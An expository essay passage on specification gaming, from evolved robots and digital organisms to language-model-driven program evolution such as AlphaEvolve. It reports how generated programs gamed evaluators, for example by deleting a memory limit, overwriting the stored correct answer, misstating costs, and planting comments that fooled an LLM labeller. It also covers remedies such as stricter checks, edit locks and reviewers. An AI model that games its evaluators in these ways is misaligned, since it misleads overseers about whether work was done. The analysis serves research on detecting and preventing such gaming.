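Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. This slowed the rise but didn't stop it, because organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication. An organism that performs a task with probability *p* has a *p*(1 − *p*) chance of skipping it during the test and performing it at the next opportunity. This chance is zero if the organism always or never performs the task, and it peaks at 25% when *p* is one half. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing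 any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Each mutant's survival depended on how it behaved in the test, so selection favoured mutants that were slow in the test and fast everywhere else. This didn't require any organism to understand that it was being tested.

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison, so they changed the answers every generation to keep evolution from building them in. But food and poison always alternated, and networks evolved that scored highly by alternating between eating and not eating while ignoring most of their sensory input. The researchers solved the problem by presenting the objects in random order.

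### Surprises that solved the problem

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking in case a leg broke. They used MAP-Elites to search for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but evolution found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

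In another experiment, Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could sense whether a nutrient was beneath them and which way to turn, but not where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. One run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end.

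Babak Hodjat at first suspected gaming when his system evolved a multiplexer, which uses some of its inputs to choose which other input to pass on. The solution seemed to have too few rules to work. His team tested it on every possible input, expecting to find an error in the scoring, but it was right every time. It needed so few rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

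### Intention, usefulness and transfer

The designer's intention, a solution's usefulness and its ability to work in other settings all seem like reasonable ways to separate discoveries from gaming, but they often disagree:

| Solution | Did what the designer intended? | Useful? | Works in other settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | No | Not for studying locomotion | Yes, a real pole also falls |
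| Vibrating soft robots | No | For finding a flaw in the simulator | No |
| The step counter | Yes | Yes, for studying evolution | Presumably only on trails of the same length |
| Thompson's tone circuit | Yes | Yes, for research | Poorly |
| The evolved radio | No, if the aim was an oscillator | Yes, for research | Only near suitable radio signals |

Judging a solution by the designer's intention comes closest to the standard definition of specification gaming. Layzell meant the score to produce an oscillator, so by this criterion the radio is gaming. But someone testing whether evolution can build a new sensor would call the same circuit a success. Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that exploiting a loophole in a benchmark is a good sign if the aim is to find out how well an algorithm can achieve a given objective.

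Designers can also have more than one intention. In one experiment, MAP-Elites searched for ways to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers disabled the gripper so that the robot could only push the box. Evolution found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open and lodged the box inside. This helped move the box to more places but defeated the purpose of disabling the gripper.

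Researchers disagree even about the elbow gait. Lehman and colleagues list it as a valid solution, while Dharna and colleagues, two of whom also organised the earlier collection, call it an exploit. They compare it with a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips after researchers removed a rule that ended each attempt when its torso dropped too low. Both gaits came from searches designed to find variety, and both searches succeeded by that standard, but an engineer who wanted upright walking would consider either gait a failure.

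Usefulness doesn't distinguish gaming from intended solutions, because gaming can be useful and intended results can be harmful. The radio was useless as an oscillator but taught Bird and Layzell something about sensors. Dharna and colleagues describe a learned controller that kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable, as intended, but used magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This caused so much mechanical strain that the reactor's physicists asked the researchers not to use the controller again. The researchers then trained a new controller without access to those coils, and it worked without the strain.

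Trying a solution in another setting is a better test for faulty environments than for flawed scores. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber evolved inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom. It found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from firing. Such tricks fail in the real game, so running the controller there would expose them. But Sims's creatures could topple just as well in the real world, so transfer wouldn't reveal that they were gaming the score. Thompson's circuit did what he wanted but transferred poorly. The radio fails the transfer test as an oscillator, though any radio needs a signal.

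Whether a solution counts as gaming depends on what the designer intended, which the designer sometimes hasn't decided in advance. The solution's usefulness and transfer are only evidence of whether it is gaming. Krakovna and colleagues accept that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, with no objective way to distinguish between them.

A result that looks impossible can be a simulator error or a real discovery. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the evolutionary search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists' model of the forces hadn't ruled this out. They corrected it, but the next results broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Mario Krenn used a program to search for quantum optics experiments. He expected two sources of photon pairs, each with three possible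 states, to give entanglement of at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but the program found a design that gave ten. The simulator was right, and Krenn's limit didn't hold because the design also used uncertainty about which source had produced the photons. This idea led to new theory, and several laboratories have since observed some of the effects it predicted.

In most of these cases, researchers identified which kind of surprise they had by examining something other than the score. Krcah watched his creatures, Layzell connected an oscilloscope, and Hodjat's team tried every input. Such checks are most reliable when they don't affect which candidates reproduce. Ofria's test did affect this, so selection favoured organisms that could pass it.

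### Why loopholes often come first

Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended outcome. They describe an experiment in which Watson and Ficici evolved real two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The experiment suggests one reason why loopholes are often simpler, although its unexpected solution was a good one. *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) describes a method in which a population of physical robots reproduce with one another while they carry out their task.

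The textbook way to steer a robot toward a light is to connect each of two light sensors to the wheel on the opposite side. If the light is to the left, the left sensor speeds up the right wheel, and the robot turns left. Evolution could set the strength of each connection, and the researchers wondered whether it would find this design. Many robots instead reached the light by spinning in loops. Spinning kept working at high speeds where the textbook design failed, even though it looks inefficient. It also coped better with differences between robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

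The researchers found that an extremely large part of the space of possible genomes produced spinning, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance and occupied a tiny part. If one type of solution fills a fraction *a* of the space and another fills a fraction *b*, a random search finds the first type before the second with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). For example, if 10% of genomes were spinners and 0.1% were textbook robots, a spinner would come first 99% of the time. Mutations would then favour spinners further, because most small changes to a spinner would produce another spinner. Selection could improve these spinners by tightening or loosening their loops.

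The argument about sparse reward also applies to loopholes. If evolution tends to find only what lies within a few mutations, and a loophole is closer than the target, evolution will usually find the loophole. Far more programs return an empty list than sort correctly, and a creature can be tall and rigid in many ways, whereas walking needs limbs and joints that work together. If the score keeps rising as candidates exploit the loophole more fully, as it did for taller creatures, the reward is also deceptive.

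Which solution a search finds first also depends on where it starts. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned Minecraft by imitating videos of human players and then practised with rewards for obtaining items. A glitch let an agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, which earned the reward even though the agent couldn't use the item. Agents that had imitated a broad range of play learned to exploit the glitch, but those that had imitated only the first few minutes of games, when players nearly always craft basic tools properly, did not. The researchers suggest that the latter agents were already good enough at crafting to be less likely to exploit it.

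### What the anecdotes leave open

Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution researchers for anecdotes through mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes in what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new, and Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes the evidence as largely observational, because someone runs a system and then finds that it took a shortcut.

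These collections show that gaming happens in many kinds of systems and under very different search methods. Reinforcement learning, for example, has produced bodies that exploit falling, much as evolution did for Sims. But the collections can't show how often gaming happens, because nobody counted the experiments in which it didn't. Thirty-two cases could have come from 100 experiments or 100,000, a rate of 32% or about 0.03%.

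Lehman and colleagues write that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often because what they selected for differs from what they meant to select for. This is an informed impression from people who have seen many runs, and they acknowledge that measuring how common surprise is would require a survey. Reporting can bias the evidence in either direction. People submit memorable stories and forget dull runs, but published papers usually leave out the bugs that researchers fixed before the final, successful experiment. Hindsight also makes a loophole look more obvious than it was.

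Some researchers now measure specification gaming directly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests how readily language models game specifications in eight settings, three of which involve programming. Because the number of attempts is known, such tests can show how often gaming occurs, but only for those models and tasks, not for evolution in general.

The anecdotes are even weaker evidence on whether richer environments cause more gaming. The evolved radio depended on a room full of physical effects, but the empty list required only an incomplete test. The closest thing to a comparison is a reinforcement learning agent that Peter Whidden trained to play Pokémon. He rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. This worked in the plain starting room, which the agent soon left. Outdoors, it stayed in one spot where moving water,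 flowers and characters kept producing new images. When Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, the agent explored the rest of the map. The more varied scene did lead to gaming, but this is one agent with one reward, and a small change fixed the problem.

One general concern about richer environments is that they can make a score hackable, meaning that switching from one possible candidate to another can raise the score while lowering the true reward. If a richer environment adds possible behaviours and leaves the old ones unchanged, it can make an unhackable score hackable but can't fix one that is already hackable. However, the added behaviours may also include better solutions and stepping stones to them, and we can't tell from the definition which ones a search will find. To find out, experimenters would have to keep the target and the score fixed, vary the richness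 of the environment, and count both the runs that game the score and the runs that reach the target.

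## Programs evolved by language models, and what guarding against gaming costs

Systems that use language models to evolve computer programs log every candidate and its score, so they can supply some of the counts that collections of anecdotes lack. They also give evolution many ways to game the score, since a program can use anything the computer running it allows, sometimes including the evaluator.

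### How the loop works

Google DeepMind introduced the best-known of these systems, AlphaEvolve, in 2025, and OpenEvolve is an open-source imitation. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, list what the user supplies: a description of the problem in words, a starting program, and an evaluation function that scores any candidate. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the loop that follows:

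1. Choose one or more parent programs from a database, favouring high scorers.
2. Put the parent's code, the problem description and instructions for improving the code into a prompt.
3. Send the prompt to a language model, which returns an edit.
4. Run the edited program and score it.
5. Store the program and its score, so that it can become a parent in turn.

A run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. To preserve variety, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve combine a MAP-Elites archive with "islands", separate populations that occasionally exchange their best programs. Only the third step differs from ordinary evolution. Earlier systems such as GenProg edited programs largely at random, whereas a language model's edits draw on the large amount of code it was trained on.

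### What a model's knowledge does to a sparse reward

A model trained on human text can sometimes earn even an all-or-nothing reward, because it has already learned many useful steps. In program evolution, it can make several coordinated changes in one edit, even if each would be useless alone, so a single edit may reach a solution that would take many random mutations.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, report ten case studies from computer systems research. In one, the task was to spread the work of a large language model over many processors. Part of the model consists of "experts", small networks that each handle some of the input. A balancing program decides how many copies of each expert to make and where to put them. The starting program placed experts one at a time in a slow loop. The best evolved program assigned them to processors in a zigzag order, handling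 them all in a few array operations. It balanced the load as well as a leading laboratory's unpublished program and ran 13 times as fast.

Other solutions used ideas from more distant fields. One balancing program used an eighteenth-century method for dividing seats in Congress among the states, and a program for ordering database transactions worked much like a ranked vote. People had found these stepping stones long ago, and the language model's training data included descriptions of them.

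Intermediate steps still mattered. The zigzag brought no gain when it first appeared, and sometimes made the balance worse. It helped only after later programs had reused it in several stages of the calculation.

The model's knowledge also may not be enough for evolution to reach a good program far from its starting point, as *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows. A language model keeps a cache of numbers for every token of its prompt, which takes up a lot of memory when the prompt is long. An eviction policy decides which tokens' entries to throw away. The researchers' best policy combined three measures of how much attention each token receives. They then started OpenEvolve from a program that used five other measures and ran it five times, for 500 iterations each. No evolved program used any of the three better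 measures, although the program's interface documented them all. From an even more distant starting point, the best candidate scored 6.2 points, far below the 45 needed to pass the first test. The researchers used a fairly small language model and acknowledge that a stronger one might succeed.

### Does evolution beat asking again?

If the model already knows the useful steps, evolution may be unnecessary, because an experimenter could ask for thousands of independent programs and keep the best. Researchers often compare the two methods, but they usually give both the same number of programs. This favours evolution, which uses more tokens per program because its prompts include the parent's code and other past programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that one evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens,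 and one independent program between 4,000 and 6,000.

They compared the two at equal cost on five tasks. Three came from computer systems: serving language models, broadcasting data between clouds and scheduling database transactions. The other two were geometry problems. The goal in circle packing is to fit circles in a square with the largest total radius, and the goal in the Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Three evolutionary methods on five tasks made 15 pairs, each with 40 runs of 200 programs. For each task, the model also wrote 8,000 independent programs.

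After the researchers removed programs that exploited the scorers, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs and was slightly behind on one. On the other three, all involving the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23 to 28%. Oved and colleagues suggest that this problem allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones.

Evolution may matter more than these figures suggest. They come from one model, gpt-5-mini. With gemini-2.5-flash, evolution's average advantage on the three systems tasks was 30%, and on cloud broadcasting it was over 50%. The number of independent programs also limited the budget, and evolution's scores were still rising when the comparison stopped. Even a 5% advantage can be large. AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles beat the best human result by 0.07%, with a total radius of 2.6358 compared with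 2.6340.

The comparison shows that a good final program is weak evidence for the value of keeping and breeding stepping stones, because on some tasks the language model supplies most of what evolution had to accumulate in Avida.

Some of the search can also happen before a program is scored. Ishibashi and colleagues replaced the single request for an edit with a coding agent, which can run its program, read the errors and try again. With the same model and 40 million tokens per run, OpenEvolve wrote about 1,510 programs and reached 2.541 on the 26 circles, while the agents wrote about 452 and reached 2.636. Each candidate went through trial and error before selection, like the learners in Hinton and Nowlan's model. With only two runs per condition, the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

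### What the scorers accepted

One of the expert-balancing programs in Cheng and colleagues' study achieved excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. The researchers had to add a rule requiring at least one copy of every expert.

In the cache experiment, two runs produced policies that were supposed to discard 88% of the cache but discarded nothing. They scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the full cache. The original code sorted the tokens so that the best came last, then kept only the last few. An edit removed the short instruction that selected those last few, a change that random mutation could also have made. The function then returned every index, and the evaluator did not check how many it returned. With the instruction restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the researchers' best policy.

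Oved and colleagues examined all five of their scorers, and three of them accepted programs that skipped most of the task:

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule containing 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloud broadcasting | A plan that sent none of the data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloud broadcasting | A plan that misstated its own cost | 2 of 113 |
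| Serving language models | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

Only the two scorers that checked the output themselves had no loophole. These rates are real, but they come from one model and one set of scorers. The same audit found no incomplete transaction schedules among 118 winning programs by gemini-2.5-flash.

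Google DeepMind's systems have produced more elaborate exploits. Alex Novikov, who worked on AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that one program found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match. A mathematician using AlphaEvolve reported a program that defined a new type of list and gave its "length" a different meaning.

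### How one exploit takes over

An exploit does more damage in evolution than in independent sampling because it can become a parent. In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments, each of five islands held at most five programs, and 70% of parents came from the top fifth by score, which is one program on a full island. An exploit that outscores the rest of its island therefore immediately becomes the parent of 70% of the new programs there. If its offspring inherit the exploit and the island keeps its highest scorers, they soon fill all five places, and every parent is then an exploit. Exchanges between islands spread it further.

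In the worst of Oved and colleagues' transaction runs, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. More than a third of all candidates in that run received the score that the exploit produces.

The legitimate programs that an exploit displaces may be valuable. In a longer cache run, evolution did find the three better measures from the distant starting program. At iteration 1,073, one of its policies scored within about half a point of the researchers' best. By iteration 1,264, an exploit that kept the whole cache had outscored it, and the search dropped the legitimate policy. The researchers found that policy only by going back through the records.

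Reporting the best of many runs makes it more likely that the reported result was gamed. In 3 of the 120 transaction runs, or 2.5%, the top-scoring result was an incomplete schedule. At that rate, the chance of this happening in at least one of 40 runs is 1 − 0.975<sup>40</sup>, or about 64%. It happened to two of the three methods. One appeared to beat independent sampling fivefold, but after the audit its advantage was 2%.

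### Stricter output checks

The most direct remedy is to check that the output is a valid answer before scoring it. Poudel and colleagues made their evaluator reject any policy that returned the wrong number of indices, repeated an index or included one that was out of range. They counted such outputs as invalid instead of giving them a low score, so a policy that keeps everything can't win on quality.

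Some checks never reject a valid program. In circle packing, the total area of 26 circles packed in a square of area 1 can't exceed 1, so the score, which is the sum of their radii, can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Any higher score is an error or an exploit, and Ishibashi and colleagues saw scores above ten billion.

Other checks are easy to make too strict. Poudel and colleagues' best policy keeps tokens in blocks of 20, so it can't always match the memory budget exactly. The exact-count rule would sometimes have rejected it, so the researchers wrote a looser rule for policies that work in blocks. That rule lets the block-selecting code set the number of tokens kept, so it is safe only if the search doesn't change that code.

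Strict checks can also discard failed programs that would have led to better ones. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, a program hit its ten-minute time limit and failed. An automatic repair step turned it into a version that took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. An evaluator that discards every failure would have removed the original program before it could be repaired.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest penalising long programs, because programs that have memorised the test answers tend to be long. But a length penalty would also count against legitimate programs that are long. With one of their three evolutionary systems, GPT-5 beat Gemini 3 on every task whose solution combined three or more techniques, and it wrote three to four times as much code.

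A check catches only the faults it tests for. The broadcasting plans that misstated their cost delivered all the data, so they passed the test for missing data. Oved and colleagues found them only by comparing each plan's description of the network with the real network.

### Limits on which code may change

A program can't disable a rule it can't edit. Cheng and colleagues observed more frequent and subtler gaming when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only a marked part. In one full rewrite, the program deleted the variable that stored the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In another, a program that was supposed only to choose routes for a broadcast left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%.

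Limits on what the model may edit have to be enforced. Poudel and colleagues had marked the function that selects tokens as off limits, but OpenEvolve neither told the model about the markers nor rejected edits that violated them. The policy that replaced the honest one at iteration 1,264 contained a rewritten version of this function. The researchers estimate that enforcing the markers would take about ten lines of code.

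Such limits rule out any solution that needs a different structure. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety. They also report that problems requiring coordinated changes to several modules are already difficult for these systems. A narrow editing region would prevent the search from finding such solutions at all.

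How much performance is lost by locking code to prevent gaming depends on where the good solutions are. In the cache problem, the method for scoring tokens accounted for 67 points of the final policy's performance, and selecting tokens in blocks instead of one at a time accounted for about 0.1. Locking the selection code would have reduced performance very little, but nobody could have known that before finding a good policy.

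### Smoother scores

A score that gives partial credit mainly addresses sparse reward. It belongs among the remedies because researchers often adjust it while closing loopholes, and because it can open new ones.

Bäuerle and colleagues quote an exchange between a mathematician and a member of the AlphaEvolve team about finding the fewest hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) that slice every edge of a shape. AlphaEvolve had stalled because the score counted only complete solutions. The mathematician suggested rewarding sets of hyperplanes that slice most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The team member proposed a high penalty for each missed edge.

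The size of the penalty matters. Suppose the score is the number of hyperplanes plus a penalty for each missed edge, and lower scores are better. A complete solution with six hyperplanes scores 6. If the penalty is 0.1, five hyperplanes that miss four edges score 5.4, so an incomplete solution beats the complete one. If the penalty is 1.5, five hyperplanes that miss one edge score 6.5, and no incomplete set of five can beat the complete set of six. Five hyperplanes that miss one edge still score better than five that miss four, which helps guide the search toward a complete set. But the search now has to keep some sets that score worse than its current best, or it will discard the near-misses that lead to a complete set of five.

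Partial credit rules out very little. Its risk is the familiar one that the extra slope leads somewhere else.

### A second reviewer

Ishibashi and colleagues added a reviewer, a second agent that reads each program after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents. The researchers tried this on circle packing with a stronger and a weaker model writing the programs, and with and without access to a database of past attempts. Each condition had the same token budget and two runs. For the runs without a reviewer, they threw out scores above 3 before reporting the best.

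| Model | Database | Best score, reviewed | Best score, not reviewed | Programs, reviewed | Programs, not reviewed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 568 | 742 | 16.6% |
| Stronger | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 338 | 452 | 7.8% |
| Weaker | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 87 | 90 | 0% |
| Weaker | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 101 | 110 | 0% |

The best valid score with review was equal or lower in all four comparisons, so the paper's own figures don't support its conclusion that review helped the stronger model. Review used tokens, and the stronger model's runs produced about a quarter fewer programs with it. This can't fully explain the lower scores, because in the third row review reduced the number of programs by only three and the score still fell. With two runs per condition, much of the difference may be luck.

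The unreviewed runs with the stronger model also reached an excellent honest score, even though the population contained exploits that scored billions of points. An exploit that dominates parent selection doesn't always prevent a good result, particularly if the good result comes first.

A reviewer may also reject honest programs that look strange, and Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often theirs did. It can also be fooled into accepting bad ones. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system that rewarded variety in programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each required. Simple puzzles began to include comments saying that they required advanced skills, and the second model copied these claims into its labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeller, but hiding comments from a reviewer would also hide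 any honest explanation of an unusual program.

### Human inspection

People can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. Poudel and colleagues caught the first cache exploit because it discarded 88% of the cache but scored almost the same as a policy that discards nothing, which shouldn't happen. They would not have had that clue if the exploit had scored 88.

Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Before each run, an automatic critic checked the set-up for known loopholes and caught many common ones, but new ones still appeared during the runs. One mathematician said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians often stopped an experiment, changed the score and began again.

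Guarding against gaming mainly takes time. A run can generate tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, so the mathematicians mostly looked at score charts and pictures of the best constructions. This inspection can confirm a winner, but it comes too late to stop an exploit from displacing other programs during the run. It also depends on what the inspector believes is possible. A physicist who rejected anything that broke the expected limit would have thrown out Krenn's ten-dimensional entanglement.

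### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that such costs reflect a deeper tension in open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new things instead of reaching one target. In ordinary optimisation, they say, the reward directly translates what the experimenter wants, whereas in open-ended search it is closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to something worthwhile. Biological evolution, for example, produced human intelligence by rewarding survival and reproduction, not intelligence itself. The less direct the connection between the reward and what the experimenter wants, the harder it is to steer the outcome by adjusting the reward.

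Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the choice between freedom and control with two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, so discoveries come quickly, including better weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share, which prevents some harm but slows progress badly. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that control may still be possible, because open-ended systems may have large-scale regularities that designers could learn to predict.

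Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, extend the argument to systems built on language models. Under the definition they adopt, an open-ended system always goes on to produce outputs that are harder to predict from what an observer knows today. Approving today's outputs therefore gives little assurance about later ones, and guidance that worked early on may stop working.

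One reply is that nobody has to predict a program to check it. The search can be as free as its designers like, as long as its results must pass a strict test before they are used. Dharna and colleagues come close to this view when they write about science, where proof, replication and expert scrutiny can separate discoveries from exploits. Mathematics is the best case, because a proof checker can verify a proof however it was found.

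The reply works less well when the check comes only at the end. Oved and colleagues' audit rejected the incomplete transaction schedules, but in three runs all the leading programs were exploits, so there was nothing usable to replace them. The cache run had found an excellent policy but lost it. Applying the check throughout the search avoids this, but then selection can favour programs that pass the check without having the property it tests for, as happened in Ofria's experiment with Avida. The obvious compromise is to run quick checks during the search and keep a separate, stricter one that never influences selection.

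A final check cannot prevent harm that a program causes while it is running, such as altering the evaluator's memory. It also requires someone to know what an acceptable result looks like, which is usually possible for AlphaEvolve because its users bring a definite problem. A truly open-ended system would produce things that nobody had asked for, and a check could only screen them for dangers that its designers had thought of. The reply therefore works for evolved programs with a testable purpose, but much less well for the open-ended search that Ecoffet and colleagues were writing about.

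### Partial measurements of the trade-off

If control reduces creativity, tighter restrictions should produce fewer or worse honest solutions. Several of these studies measured part of this effect. The reviewer experiment compared scores with and without a safeguard, but it had few runs and didn't measure how varied the solutions were or how many good programs the safeguard wrongly rejected.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of guidance instead of safeguards. Hints about grouping transactions into batches led the search to worse designs, and without them it found a policy 30% faster. On another task, starting every island from the best published program capped the score at 0.74, while a mixture of simpler and stronger starting programs reached 0.78. But hints also helped searches that had stalled. On cloud broadcasting, a suggestion about the shape of the network improved the score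 by 48%.

Restrictions also helped sometimes. After the failed cache runs, Poudel and colleagues confined editing to the scoring formula and made the three better measures required inputs. One run of 500 iterations then reached 90.1, compared with 73.4 for the original run from the old starting program. Because they made both changes at once, the gain may have come from giving the model the measures rather than from narrowing the editing region.

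FunSearch is a clearer case. The researchers were looking for large cap sets, which are sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. They noticed that some of the best programs from a freer search treated certain points as interchangeable, so they restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry. Searching this smaller space soon yielded much larger sets, and with them the biggest improvement in the known lower bound in 20 years.

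None of these experiments varied the strictness of a safeguard while counting both the exploits it stopped and the legitimate solutions it ruled out. Still, they are evidence against a simple trade-off between control and creativity, because the effect of a restriction depended on whether it excluded the part of the search space that contained the good solutions.
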